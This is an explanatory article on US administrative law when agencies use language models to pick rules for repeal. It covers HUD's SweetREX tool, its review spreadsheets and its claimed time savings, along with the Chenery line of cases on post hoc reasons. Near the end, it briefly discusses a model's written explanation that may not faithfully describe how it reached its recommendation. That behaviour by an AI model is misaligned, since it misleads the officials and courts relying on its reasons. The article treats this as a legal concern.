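# Reasoned explanation requirements when US agencies use language models to decide which rules to keep or repeal

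## How federal rules are made, repealed and reviewed in court

Federal agencies carry out statutes by issuing rules, also called regulations, which bind the public much as statutes do. They publish more than 2,000 final rules a year on average, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Agencies can also repeal, or rescind, rules. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) governs both issuing and repealing rules, and under it a court upholds an agency's decision only if the reasons the agency gave when it acted are adequate. Since 2025 some agencies have used large language models, AI systems that produce text in answer to instructions, in this work. The Small Business Administration used one to find regulations that affect small businesses, and the U.S. DOGE Service, President Trump's cost-cutting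 office, proposed to use AI to rescind half of all federal regulations, according to Dooling and Ascher's *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and the Administrative Procedure Act*.

Suppose a housing agency gives a language model its regulations, one section at a time, and asks which of them the statute does not require. The model recommends deleting a section that requires landlords to give tenants written notice before an inspection, and it adds a paragraph of explanation. An official reads the paragraph and agrees, the agency repeals the section, and a tenants' association sues. The judge asks why the agency repealed the rule. The agency's lawyers might point to the model's paragraph, what the official thought on reading it, the explanation the agency published with the repeal, or arguments they have worked out since. The law treats these answers very differently,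 and the differences begin with the procedure an agency must follow before repealing a rule.

### From proposal to final rule

Most rules go through notice and comment, the procedure in section 553 of the APA. The agency first publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice must cite the agency's legal authority and give either the terms of the proposal or a description of the issues (section 553, U.S. Code, *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*). Since 2023 it must also link to a plain-language summary of no more than 100 words. Anyone interested may then send in written data, views or arguments. Section 553 sets no minimum comment period, but agencies typically allow at least 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026).

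After considering the comments, the agency publishes the final rule with the "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose that section 553 requires. This statement appears in the preamble, the explanation printed before the rule's text, where the agency also answers the significant comments. Preambles are usually long, and those of large rules can run to hundreds of pages, largely because agencies write them with a future lawsuit in mind.

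Repealing a rule follows the same process as making one, because the APA defines "rule making" as the process for "formulating, amending, or repealing a rule". The housing agency therefore cannot repeal the inspection section on a recommendation alone. It must propose the repeal, hear objections from tenants and landlords, and publish its reasons. A new rule normally cannot take effect until 30 days after publication, but section 553 waives this delay for a rule that "relieves a restriction", as many repeals do.

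An agency may get the idea for a repeal from a staff lawyer, a trade association, or a model used for rule triage, which means sorting many rules into groups such as keep and delete before anyone decides on each. Section 553 does not regulate this step. Its duties apply to what the agency publishes, receives and concludes afterwards.

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews significant proposed and final rules before publication under Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. According to the Congressional Research Service, OIRA checks that a rule fits the President's policy preferences and gathers the views of other agencies. For economically significant rules, broadly those with an annual effect of $100 million or more, it also examines the agency's analysis of costs and benefits. The order gives outsiders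 no right to sue over a poor or hurried review, so OIRA review supplements judicial review but does not replace it.

### Good cause and the fast track for repeals

An agency may skip notice and comment when it finds, for good cause, that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It must include that finding and a brief statement of reasons in the rule itself. The APA does not define these grounds. GAO explains that, in practice, agencies call comment impracticable when they face a deadline and contrary to the public interest in an emergency. They call it unnecessary when they are making technical corrections or when comments could have little effect on the result, such as when a statute has already fixed the rule's content.

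GAO examined 116 major rules that agencies issued between January 2013 and January 2025 as "interim final" rules, which take effect first and invite comment later. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of them. They said that seeking comment first would be contrary to the public interest in 75 rules, impracticable in 53 and unnecessary in only 13; many rules cited more than one ground. GAO did not assess whether these claims were sound, and its data end on the day President Trump returned to office.

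The new administration has since given the good cause exception a larger role. *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, a presidential memorandum of April 9, 2025, ordered agencies to repeal "facially unlawful" regulations without notice and comment wherever the exception applies. It lists ten Supreme Court decisions that agencies should check their rules against, including *Loper Bright* (2024), which ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Under the memorandum's reasoning, comment is unnecessary where a Supreme Court ruling requires the repeal, and keeping an unlawful rule in force harms the public interest. Agencies must briefly state why good cause applies to each repeal. If an agency flags a rule but decides to keep it, it must send OIRA a one-page summary explaining the decision.

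A contributor to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, defended the policy by arguing that an agency has no power to keep a rule that conflicts with a statute or binding precedent. This argument is persuasive when a court has already settled that the rule is illegal, but weaker when the agency has inferred the illegality itself, because commenters might dispute that inference. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *OIRA Urges Agencies to Invoke APA Good-Cause Exception for Unlawful Rules* quotes later OIRA guidance aimed at rules that are unlawful "in the agency's current view". The foundation, an advocacy group that generally favors less regulation, warns agencies to use good cause "only in the rarest of circumstances". Its concern is that courts decide questions of law for themselves, so an agency that misjudges a rule's legality can lose both its excuse for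 skipping comment and its ground for the repeal.

The same guidance, an OIRA memo of October 2025, shortened White House review, for which Executive Order 12866 allows about 90 days. According to Sidley's *OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs Issues New Guidance*, the memo set presumptive limits of 28 days for deregulatory actions that rest on a factual record and 14 days for repeals of facially unlawful rules, and it appears to let agencies decide which category a repeal belongs in. The Regulatory Review's *DOGE Is Dead, But Deregulation Is Just Getting Started* (2025) predicted that analytical rigor would suffer, though it found reviews only slightly shorter in the first weeks. If an agency accepts a model's triage label that a rule lacks statutory support, the repeal may proceed with no public comment and two weeks of White House review.

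### What a court does with a repeal

Anyone harmed by a final agency action can usually challenge it in federal court. Under section 706 of the APA, the court must "hold unlawful and set aside" action that exceeds the agency's statutory authority, violates the Constitution, skips a required procedure, or is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". In arbitrary-and-capricious review, the judge decides whether the agency acted and explained itself reasonably, and need not think the policy wise. Raw Story's *Judge thrashes DHS' 'arbitrary and capricious' gambit* (2026) covered one successful challenge, in which a federal judge struck down a Department of Homeland Security rule on November 16, 2026. The rule had sharply shortened visas for foreign students, researchers, teachers and journalists.

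Courts normally decide these cases without a trial, working from the administrative record, the materials that the agency's decision-makers considered. The tenants' association could not ordinarily call the housing official to testify about how closely anyone had read the model's paragraph. Section 706 also requires judges to take account of "prejudicial error", so a harmless mistake does not invalidate a rule. An agency whose model misread a regulation would probably argue that the mistake did not change the outcome.

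Under the *Chenery* rule, named after Supreme Court decisions of 1943 and 1947, a court judges an agency's action only on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. Courts generally disregard reasons that lawyers supply afterwards, which are known as post hoc rationalizations.

Under *State Farm* (1983), an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Rulemaking Process*, 2013). The agency in that case had rescinded a car-safety rule, and the Court held the rescission to the same standard as the adoption of a new rule.

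When a challenger wins, the usual remedy is vacatur, an order that cancels the agency's action for everyone. Vacating a repeal ordinarily brings the old rule back. Courts sometimes return a flawed decision to the agency but leave it in force while the agency reconsiders it. Under section 705, they can also postpone a rule's effective date while a case is pending.

In November 2026 the Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to narrow the reach of vacatur, according to Reuters' *At the Supreme Court, Trump aims to cut the power of judges* (2026). The case began when Texas medical providers and others challenged a rule on surprise medical bills, and the department wants relief to cover only those who sue, according to Raw Story's *Trump's new Supreme Court bid could keep unlawful rules in force* (2026). That limit would be especially awkward for repeals, because people who challenge a repeal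 have often benefited from a rule that bound somebody else. The Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) describes Justice Kavanaugh's argument that such plaintiffs would have no effective remedy unless courts could vacate the whole action. In the housing case, an order limited to the association's members might require a landlord to notify one tenant but not the tenant next door.

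### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, its developer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, then trains it further to follow instructions. A user supplies a prompt containing instructions and any accompanying material. Here, the prompt might include the inspection section, the housing statute and the question of whether the statute requires the section. The model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats to produce the output.

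Randomness usually enters when the software picks each token from the probabilities the model assigns. Suppose that at the token that decides the recommendation, the model gives "delete" a probability of 0.6 and "keep" 0.4. If the software picks at random in those proportions, ten runs of an identical prompt will produce about six recommendations to delete and four to keep. A setting called temperature, *T*, changes the odds by raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. At *T* = 0.5, the software squares the two figures, to 0.36 and 0.16, and the chance of "delete" rises to 0.36/0.52, or about 69 percent. As *T* approaches zero, the chance of picking the more likely token approaches 100 percent.

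Even at that setting, answers can vary. Servers process many requests together, and the grouping can alter how the arithmetic rounds, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. The vendor may also update the model, and rewording the prompt in a way that looks trivial to a person can shift the probabilities. Early tokens also affect later ones. Once the output contains a recommendation to delete, the explanation that follows will tend to support it, because the model is continuing a text that already favors deletion. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which changes the order of the text but not how the model generates it.

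None of this by itself makes a repeal arbitrary. Two officials with the same file may also disagree, and either view is lawful if the agency gives good reasons for adopting it. But a single saved output doesn't show whether the model would have recommended deletion in 99 runs out of 100 or in 55. An agency can learn that only by repeating the prompt and keeping the results.

### What reason-giving is for

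Writing out a justification disciplines the person who decides. Aida argues in *Ticking the Boxes*, an essay on AI and notice and comment, that drafting a defense of a settled conclusion can expose its gaps and sometimes change the writer's mind. Aida concedes the objection from critics of the APA that agencies become attached to their proposals long before comments arrive, and grants that the evidence on this is unclear. The case that writing disciplines the decision-maker therefore rests more on common experience than on measurement. Section 553 treats a written answer to a comment as a sign that somebody thought about the comment, and that inference is less safe now that a language model can produce the answer without anyone doing the thinking.

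Reasons also give judges something to check. A court lacks the staff and authority to redo a housing agency's policy work, but it can compare the agency's stated reason with the statute and the record. If the agency repealed the inspection section because the statute does not require it, the judge can read the statute to confirm that and ask why the agency dropped a rule that the statute permits. If the agency gives no reason, the judge is left to approve the repeal without checking the reasoning or to substitute a personal view of housing policy.

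A stated reason gives the public something to respond to. GAO lists better rules, fair treatment of the people affected and political accountability among the benefits that courts and others attribute to public participation, and each depends on commenters knowing what they are arguing against. Tenants who read that landlords already give notice voluntarily can send in evidence that many do not, but they cannot respond to an instruction to a model that they have never seen. Aida describes a hypothetical agency that prompts a model to "rebut and reject all critical comments". The replies might look thorough and courteous, and nothing in the published preamble would reveal the instruction. Unless the agency disclosed the prompt, the tenants would have to seek it through litigation or request it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives anyone access to agency records unless an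 exemption applies.

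## How agencies use language models to sort rules

The fullest public record of a language model sorting federal rules comes from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). In April 2025, some of its public housing staff learned by email that a "DOGE team" would study how AI could check all of their office's regulations against the underlying statutes. By July, DOGE had built its proposal to rescind half of all federal regulations around the resulting tool. *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations*, by Hannah Natanson and colleagues in the Washington Post (2025), describes the tool using leaked slides, in which DOGE named it the "DOGE AI Deregulation Decision Tool". It is also called SweetREX, after its main developer, Christopher Sweet, who had until recently been a third-year college student. Sweet told federal staff on a call that it ran primarily on Google's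 Gemini models, according to Wired's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming to Slash US Government Regulation* (2025).

The two names almost certainly refer to one tool, because HUD's guide for reviewers is titled *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026). HUD released the guide, along with slides and a longer set of instructions, after a FOIA request from Democracy Forward, a legal group that opposes much of the Trump administration's agenda. These records show what went into the tool and what staff did with the results, but HUD withheld the prompts.

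### From rule text to recommendation

SweetREX worked through HUD's regulations one numbered section at a time. For each section, the software found the statutes that the regulation cites as its authority, fetched their text from the House of Representatives' online U.S. Code, and gave it to the model along with the section. The model then classified the section as "statutorily required" or not, with an explanation. It could still mark single clauses for removal in a section it classified as required, so each recommendation was keep, delete or partial delete. An example in the guide, from federal sugar-marketing rules, brackets two penalty clauses for deletion and leaves a third in place.

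"Statutorily required" is a demanding test. Congress often lets an agency write whatever rules it finds necessary to run a program, and such a rule can be lawful even though no statute requires it. A "no" from the model therefore does not mean the rule is illegal.

The DOGE team also gave reviewers nine criteria for judging a rule, which it said came from *Loper Bright* and Executive Order 14219, President Trump's February 2025 order to review existing regulations. The first four concern legal authority, such as whether a rule has a clear basis in the best reading of the statute. Three others are policy judgments: whether a rule's private costs appear to outweigh its public benefits, whether it impedes innovation or economic development, and whether it unduly burdens businesses. Another covers rules that classify people by race, and the last covers rules that merely restate the statute. The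 model could therefore flag a rule for repeating the statute as well as for departing from it.

The slide on the model's inputs lists only statutory material and doesn't mention cost data, the rule's original preamble, or any evidence of how the rule works in practice. A model given only statutory material could compare a regulation with a statute, but it would have to rely on general knowledge from its training to assess costs and benefits. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that it was "just infeasible" for a language model to make reasoned judgments under a decision as recent and sweeping as *Loper Bright*. That may underrate current models, but even a better model would need someone to supply the missing evidence or let it look for that evidence.

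### How HUD staff reviewed the output

HUD's policy staff received the results as a spreadsheet with one row per section. Under the instructions, "the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case", and anyone who disagreed was to record the disagreement and the reasons in the columns provided. Scott Langmack, a member of the DOGE team, forwarded the instructions in late May and early June 2025, according to Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions*. Democracy Forward had to infer that AI produced the spreadsheets, since the instructions refer only to "the system". The reviewer guide largely confirms this, since it states that "the LLM" will include any changes that reviewers explain.

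Reviewers answered each finding with AGREE, DISAGREE or EXCLUDE. EXCLUDE was for sections that needed separate treatment, such as those that another rulemaking already covered. A reviewer who agreed with a deletion had almost nothing more to do. A reviewer who wanted to keep a section that the model had marked for deletion had to write about three or four sentences, ideally explaining why the section was essential to the agency's mission, its statutory obligations or the integrity of the program. A reviewer who wanted to delete a section that the model had marked to keep had to write about one sentence.

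Scholars writing on Notice & Comment concluded that HUD treated the recommendations as "presumptively correct", but DOGE's slides repeatedly stated that agency policy and legal teams "make all the decisions". The Americans for Prosperity Foundation welcomed that statement in *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* (2025) but asked whether agencies would heed it. The instructions support both descriptions. Staff could overrule the model, and could even keep a rule that no statute required if they found it necessary for another reason, but overruling the model took more work than agreeing with it. The share of recommended deletions that HUD staff reversed would show how much this extra work mattered, but HUD has not published it.

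One HUD employee told the Post that the tool had made several errors, including places where it reported that a regulation went beyond the statute. "The AI read the language wrong, and it is actually correct," the employee said of the regulation. This single anonymous account gives no error rate. It shows that a careful reader could catch such errors, but the number that hurried readers missed is unknown.

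Under the plan, HUD's lawyers would next check the spreadsheet and upload it, and the software would return a marked-up regulation, a notice of proposed rulemaking and a direct final rule. An agency publishes a direct final rule without a prior proposal when it expects no serious objection. The software would draft both the notice and the direct final rule because the extra effort was minimal. The lawyers would then edit the drafts and send them to OIRA. HUD's Office of General Counsel had lost 39 percent of its staff by June 2025, including many managing attorneys, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in the Revolving Door Project's *DOGE* (2026).

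The drafts came with preambles. According to the guide, explanations that reviewers entered in the spreadsheet would be "used in the drafting" of these documents. A reviewer's explanation for one cell could therefore appear, after editing, among the agency's published reasons.

### The targets and the time savings

In its July 2025 slides, DOGE estimated that there were 200,000 federal regulations. It classed 50 percent as not required by law, 38 percent as required by statute, and 12 percent as not required but needed by the agency. Agencies were to finish their lists by September 1, and DOGE would then combine them into "a delete list of 50% of all Federal Regulations", as quoted in Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool that would put half of all federal regulations on a 'delete list'* (2025). The last repeals were due by January 20, 2026. DOGE had estimated the share of regulations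 to delete before most agencies had used the tool, and The Washington Post could not establish where the percentages came from.

DOGE also claimed that repealing these rules would be worth $3.3 trillion a year. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favors deregulation, found that DOGE had added up several overlapping estimates of what regulation costs and divided the sum by two, assuming that half the rules cause half the cost. Cato's counterexample is Regulation E, a banking rule. One section, with 1.5 percent of the rule's words, accounted for 47 percent of the violations that bank examiners cited, so an agency could delete most of such a regulation and save very little.

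DOGE cited "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at HUD in under two weeks as proof that the tool worked. The number of reviewers is not public, but over ten eight-hour days, one person would have had about four and a half minutes for each section, and ten people dividing the sections would have had about 44. A HUD spokesperson told the Post that the department had completed no decisions on using AI to cut regulations, so DOGE was probably counting answers in the spreadsheet.

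DOGE's best-known figure is a 93 percent reduction in labor. The slides that HUD released list average hours per regulatory section, apparently for the legal team alone. Drafting the proposal falls from 10 hours to 0.5, analyzing and answering "100,000+ comments" from 10 to 0.2, and drafting the final rule from 10 to 0.5. The totals, 30 hours and 1.2, amount to a 96 percent reduction. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* gives totals of 36 hours and 2.4, which match the 93 percent figure, and describes them as the time needed to review the comments. They look more like totals for the whole process, including the policy staff's hours. The slides leaked to the Post estimate that repealing 100,000 rules takes 3.6 million hours, which is also 36 hours per rule.

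The choice of figure changes the time available for each comment, assuming 100,000 of them:

| Figures used | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Comment step alone, from HUD's slides | 10 hours, or 0.36 seconds per comment | 0.2 hours, or 0.007 seconds per comment |
| Totals that FedScoop gives for comment review | 36 hours, or 1.3 seconds per comment | 2.4 hours, or 0.09 seconds per comment |

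The 0.2 hours in the first row is 12 minutes, which probably explains two figures reported elsewhere. The figure of 0.01 seconds per comment is 0.007 seconds rounded up. The figure of 12 minutes of human review per proposal seems to be a misreading, because the 12 minutes cover only the comments. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026), a report by the Lever, said that processing more than 100,000 comments took under half an hour, which fits the first row.

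Under either interpretation, staff would not read the comments. Someone who reads 250 words a minute can read 3,000 words in 12 minutes, perhaps a dozen short letters. Under the plan, the software would group the comments by argument and summarize each group. Staff would review the groups and select the arguments that belonged in the final rule, and a draft would arrive by email within minutes.

The figures for work without the tool are no more believable, since they would require staff to read and answer each comment in 1.3 seconds. The former Labor Department official told FedScoop that reviewing comments often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted to issue quickly. The slide makes more sense if "100,000+" describes what the software could handle and the hours describe an ordinary section that draws few comments, but then it doesn't show how long a heavily contested rule would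 take. DOGE scheduled the comment tool for August 1 and the final-rule tool for September 1, so the savings it advertised in July for those steps were forecasts.

### What became of the plan

It is not known whether any rule or repeal HUD has published began with a SweetREX recommendation. A person familiar with the FOIA records told FedScoop that the question cannot be answered from those records or the Federal Register. HUD's public inventory of AI uses does not list the tool, and its press office did not respond when FedScoop asked whether the department had deployed it.

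The government seems to have gradually abandoned the 50 percent target. When the Post asked about it in July 2025, a White House spokesman said that "no single plan has been approved or green-lit". OIRA's *Final Accounting for Fiscal Year 2025 under EO 14192* counted 646 deregulatory actions across the government in the year to September 30, 2025. That number can't be compared directly with a target of 100,000 rules, because one action can repeal many rules and the count ends almost four months before DOGE's deadline. Still, to reach the target, those actions would have had to remove about 155 rules each on average. Staffing was part of the problem. An official told the Post that job cuts had left agencies with too few people to write the repeal notices.

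DOGE had also claimed that the tool wrote "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Post could not confirm that the bureau had used AI, and OIRA lists the bureau among the agencies with no deregulatory actions that year. The tool may have produced drafts that the bureau never finished, or the bureau may have taken steps that OIRA does not count.

### Drafting rules and sorting comments at other agencies

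The Transportation Department planned to use a language model to write rules as well as to repeal them. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department had shown more than 100 employees how its version of Gemini could draft a notice of proposed rulemaking. Staff recalled that the presenter estimated the model could do 80 to 90 percent of the writing and dismissed most preamble text as "word salad". In the demonstration, Gemini turned a few keywords into something that resembled a proposed rule, though one employee noticed that the regulatory text seemed to be missing.

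Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, set a goal of going from an idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days, and said Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. "We want good enough," Zerzan told colleagues, according to meeting notes. A staff member said the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which had not yet been published. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. The presenter expected staff to catch the model's mistakes, but the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since President Trump's return to office.

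At HUD, people responded to recommendations the model had already made, whereas officials at Transportation could settle on a policy first and then use the model to draft the document justifying it. A sorting error may lead an agency to repeal the wrong rule, while a drafting error may leave a sensible decision with a bad explanation.

Sorting public comments is the more common use. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral, and the Transportation Department uses AI agents to categorize comments and detect their sentiment, according to Bloomberg's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). These tools can save a lot of time on mass mailings. But one letter that identifies a flaw in the agency's data can matter more than 50,000 form letters, and a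 label such as "opposes" does not record the flaw.

Democracy Forward has also obtained records confirming that the Department of Veterans Affairs used AI to repeal guidance documents, which explain an agency's policies but normally do not bind the public as rules do. In a February 2025 playbook, the General Services Administration urged agencies to use AI to review their policies against the administration's priorities. Democracy Forward is tracking AI use at the Treasury and other agencies. It has sent requests to more than fifteen agencies but is still waiting for a meaningful response to most of them.

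The use of software to find outdated rules predates DOGE and has support outside it. The Department of Health and Human Services used an AI tool in 2020 to find archaic language and defunct provisions in its rules. Cato notes that Ohio, Virginia and San Francisco have used AI to trim their rules, and San Francisco found a requirement for regular reports on newspaper racks that no longer exist. Errors in this kind of cleanup are usually easy to spot because anyone can check facts such as whether the racks still exist.

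Virginia's program goes further. Under an executive order from then-Governor Glenn Youngkin, its agencies analyze the costs and benefits of every regulation and guidance document they issue. Reeve Bull, a defender of the program, argued on Notice & Comment that AI now makes it practical to do the same for existing rules. In the program's own testing, the AI tool produced a very preliminary analysis in about 20 seconds. A fuller analysis took 15 to 20 minutes because the tool searched the web for studies to cite. When the tool cannot find a source for a number, it makes "an educated guess" and discloses this.

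According to this description, which comes from a supporter, Virginia's tool looks for the kind of evidence missing from HUD's list of inputs, and a reviewer can see which numbers are guesses. Those are real advantages, but fast estimates aren't necessarily right. An official would still need to check whether the studies apply to the rule in question, which could easily take longer than 20 minutes.

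### An invented spreadsheet row

The row below uses a simplified version of HUD's spreadsheet layout, but the rule, rationale and reviewer are fictional.

| Rule | Model's recommendation | Model's rationale | Reviewer's response | Reviewer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of subsidized housing must keep records of repairs for three years | Delete, not required by statute | "The statute requires owners to maintain their units but does not require them to keep repair records." | AGREE | (blank) |

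The last cell is blank because HUD's instructions asked reviewers for an explanation only if they disagreed with the recommendation or its rationale. The row doesn't show whether this reviewer looked at the statute or knew why the agency had wanted the records.

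## Chenery: reasons must be the agency's own and given when it acts

The reviewer in that hypothetical row gave no reason for repealing the record-keeping rule, though good ones may exist. Inspectors may never ask for the records, or owners may keep them anyway for tax purposes. But under the *Chenery* principle, neither the agency's lawyers nor the judge can supply such a reason after the repeal. The principle comes from a dispute over shares in a utility company.

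### The two Chenery decisions

In the late 1930s Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company, needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to reorganize under a 1935 statute. While the SEC considered successive plans, C. T. Chenery and other officers and directors bought almost 8 percent of the company's preferred shares. They paid about $328,000 for shares that the 1940 plan would have converted into stock with a book value of about $1.16 million. The SEC accepted that they had bought honestly, openly and at a fair price. It still required them to surrender the shares at cost plus 4 percent interest, because it believed that courts forbade fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to act for others, to trade in this way.

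In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for the Supreme Court majority that the court decisions the SEC had cited contained no such prohibition. The SEC's lawyers made a better argument, that managers control the timing and terms of a reorganization and that the SEC knew from long experience how much power this gave them. Frankfurter agreed that the SEC could act against abuses of this kind, but its order had relied on court precedents instead. The Court therefore judged the order only on those precedents and sent the case back.

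Frankfurter explained why judges could not uphold the order on a better argument than the SEC's own. An appeals court normally upholds a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason, since sending the case back would waste time. It cannot do so when the result depends on a fact that only a jury may find. Frankfurter treated an agency's policy judgments the same way, writing that "a judicial judgment cannot be made to do service for an administrative judgment". Congress had asked the SEC to decide what was fair to investors, so a judge who upheld the order because such trades are dangerous would be making the SEC's decision for it.

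The SEC had treated a policy choice as though the law had already settled it. A triage tool that sorts rules by whether a statute requires them can lead an agency to make the same mistake. Suppose the agency says in its preamble that it must repeal the record-keeping rule because no statute requires it. That is usually wrong, since agencies may keep many rules that a statute merely permits. A court would reject a repeal justified that way, even if the agency could have lawfully repealed the rule to save owners money.

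Three justices dissented in 1943. Justice Hugo Black thought that the SEC's reasoning was already clear and complained that the Court was only making the agency "use more words". In February 1945 the SEC reached the same result again, this time relying on its own experience with reorganizations, and in 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the new order. Justice Frank Murphy, one of the 1943 dissenters, wrote that the first decision had rejected only the SEC's reasons and left the outcome open. He added that an agency must state its reasons clearly enough that a court need not "guess at the theory underlying the agency's action".

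Justice Robert Jackson, joined in dissent by Frankfurter, pointed out that neither the evidence nor the statute had changed. He argued that judicial review would become "a hopeless formality" if an agency could win by rewriting its opinion. In a letter to Chief Justice Harlan Stone nine days before the first decision, Frankfurter (1943) had agreed that a general SEC rule against such trading would have created "a totally different situation". He preferred to hint at this in the opinion, because the SEC might take a plain statement as an invitation to issue such a rule.

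### Reasons that arrive too late

Later cases applied the rule to explanations from people other than the agency's decision-makers. In *Burlington Truck Lines v. United States* (1962), the Interstate Commerce Commission had licensed a new trucking company after a union boycott disrupted freight service in Nebraska. It never explained why it did this instead of ordering existing carriers to handle the freight, as it could have. Government lawyers offered an explanation on appeal, but the Supreme Court refused to consider it, holding that courts may not accept "appellate counsel's post hoc rationalizations for agency action".

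In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Court applied the same rule to statements from officials. The Secretary of Transportation had approved a highway through a Memphis park. The statute allowed this only if no "feasible and prudent" alternative existed, but he did not explain why none did. During the lawsuit, the government submitted affidavits to show that he had considered the matter properly. The Court dismissed them as post hoc and ordered the lower court to review the decision on the full record that was before the Secretary when he made it. The demand for proper reasons changed the result in this case. The Secretary reconsidered and, in 1973, declined to approve the route, and the highway was never built through the park.

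*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) is the closest precedent for an agency that wants to improve its explanation after losing. In September 2017 Acting Secretary Elaine Duke ended Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), which let about 700,000 people who had come to the country as children live and work there temporarily. Duke relied on the attorney general's conclusion that the program was illegal. A district judge found this explanation inadequate and gave the department 90 days to provide a fuller one. The new secretary, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a memo that left Duke's decision in place and added policy reasons, including the value of sending a clear message that the government would enforce immigration law consistently.

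Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a majority of five, said the department could either explain Duke's original reason more fully, without adding new ones, or make a new decision. A new decision could rest on new reasons, but the department would have to follow the procedures for a new action. Nielsen had kept the old decision, so the Court ignored the new policy reasons. It then found Duke's original reason inadequate. The attorney general's legal objection mainly concerned the benefits that came with DACA, such as permission to work, and Duke had not considered keeping the protection from deportation without them. She had also not considered how people had come to rely on the program.

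Justice Brett Kavanaugh would have considered Nielsen's memo because, in his view, the ban applied to arguments that lawyers make in court, whereas Nielsen ran the department and had issued an official explanation. Roberts replied that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". An agency therefore cannot defend an old repeal with new reasons written by a model, even if its highest official signs them. To rely on those reasons, it would have to repeal the rule again.

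### When the stated reason is not the real one

An agency that gives its reasons on time can still lose in court if it made them up. In March 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. The main reason in his memo was a Justice Department request for better data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Emails and testimony later showed that Ross had wanted the question since early 2017, and that Commerce staff had tried to get two other offices to request it before the Justice Department agreed.

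In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court held that the evidence could support a citizenship question on the census and that Commerce Secretary Ross had the authority to ask one. It still sent the decision back because the voting-rights explanation "seems to have been contrived". Chief Justice Roberts wrote that agencies must offer "genuine justifications for important decisions", reasons that courts and the public can scrutinize.

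The same opinion allows ordinary agency practices, such as an official taking office with a policy already in mind and asking staff lawyers to build the legal case for it. A court may not reject a stated reason merely because the agency also had unstated ones. Ross lost because his stated reason did not match the history of the decision, and the Court had unusually full evidence of that history.

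### Which texts count

The timeline below follows the record-keeping rule from the spreadsheet to a lawsuit. The dates are as fictional as the rule.

| Date | Event | Does the text count as the agency's reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| March 3 | The model marks the rule "delete" | No. The label contains no reason |
| March 3 | The model writes that the statute does not require repair records | Only if the agency later adopts it |
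| March 10 | A reviewer enters AGREE and leaves the explanation blank | No. The reviewer has no power to repeal the rule |
| October 1 | The official with that power signs the final rule and its preamble | Yes |
| October 8 | The rule and preamble appear in the Federal Register | Yes. This is the text that the official signed |
| February 2 | Government lawyers use a model to write a new rationale for their brief | No, unless it only defends reasons already in the preamble |

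The agency acts when the authorized official signs. It might argue that it adopted the model's rationale on March 10 because a blank explanation implied agreement, but the blank would show, at most, what one reviewer thought.

If the agency includes the model's sentence in the preamble, the sentence becomes the agency's own reason, and the agency must defend it like any other. The agency would then have given the reason when it acted, but that would not make the reason a good one. The lack of a statutory requirement for repair records explains why the agency may repeal the rule, but not why it wants to.

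Suppose instead that the preamble omits the model's sentence but the official signed an internal memo on October 1 that adopted it. The agency can then argue that the memo supports the rule, because it dates from the decision and courts will uphold an imperfect explanation if they can reasonably discern the agency's path. But this argument is weak for a rule, because section 553 requires the agency to put its statement of basis and purpose in the rule itself. If the official never adopted the rationale anywhere, a court will not assume that the official relied on it, even if everyone involved found it convincing. It is a separate question whether the official must also have thought the reasons through or may sign what a model wrote.

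The reasons in the February brief fail because they came after the agency acted, regardless of how strong they are or whether a lawyer or a model wrote them. The lawyers may still point to evidence in the record that supports the preamble's reasons, and they may argue about what the statute means, which the court decides for itself.

In *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, Ping extends *Chenery* to the model, arguing that because agencies may not justify their choices after the fact, a model's explanation should describe the steps that actually led to its output. This would be a sensible standard for an agency choosing a tool, but it goes further than the cases do. *Chenery* concerns the grounds on which the agency acted. If an official reads the model's explanation, finds it persuasive and puts it in the preamble before signing, the agency has given its reason on time, even if the model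 reached its answer differently. The mismatch matters more if the agency tells the court that the model's analysis is itself evidence for the repeal, because it is then a problem if the explanation does not faithfully describe that analysis.

### When the agency decides first and asks the model to justify it

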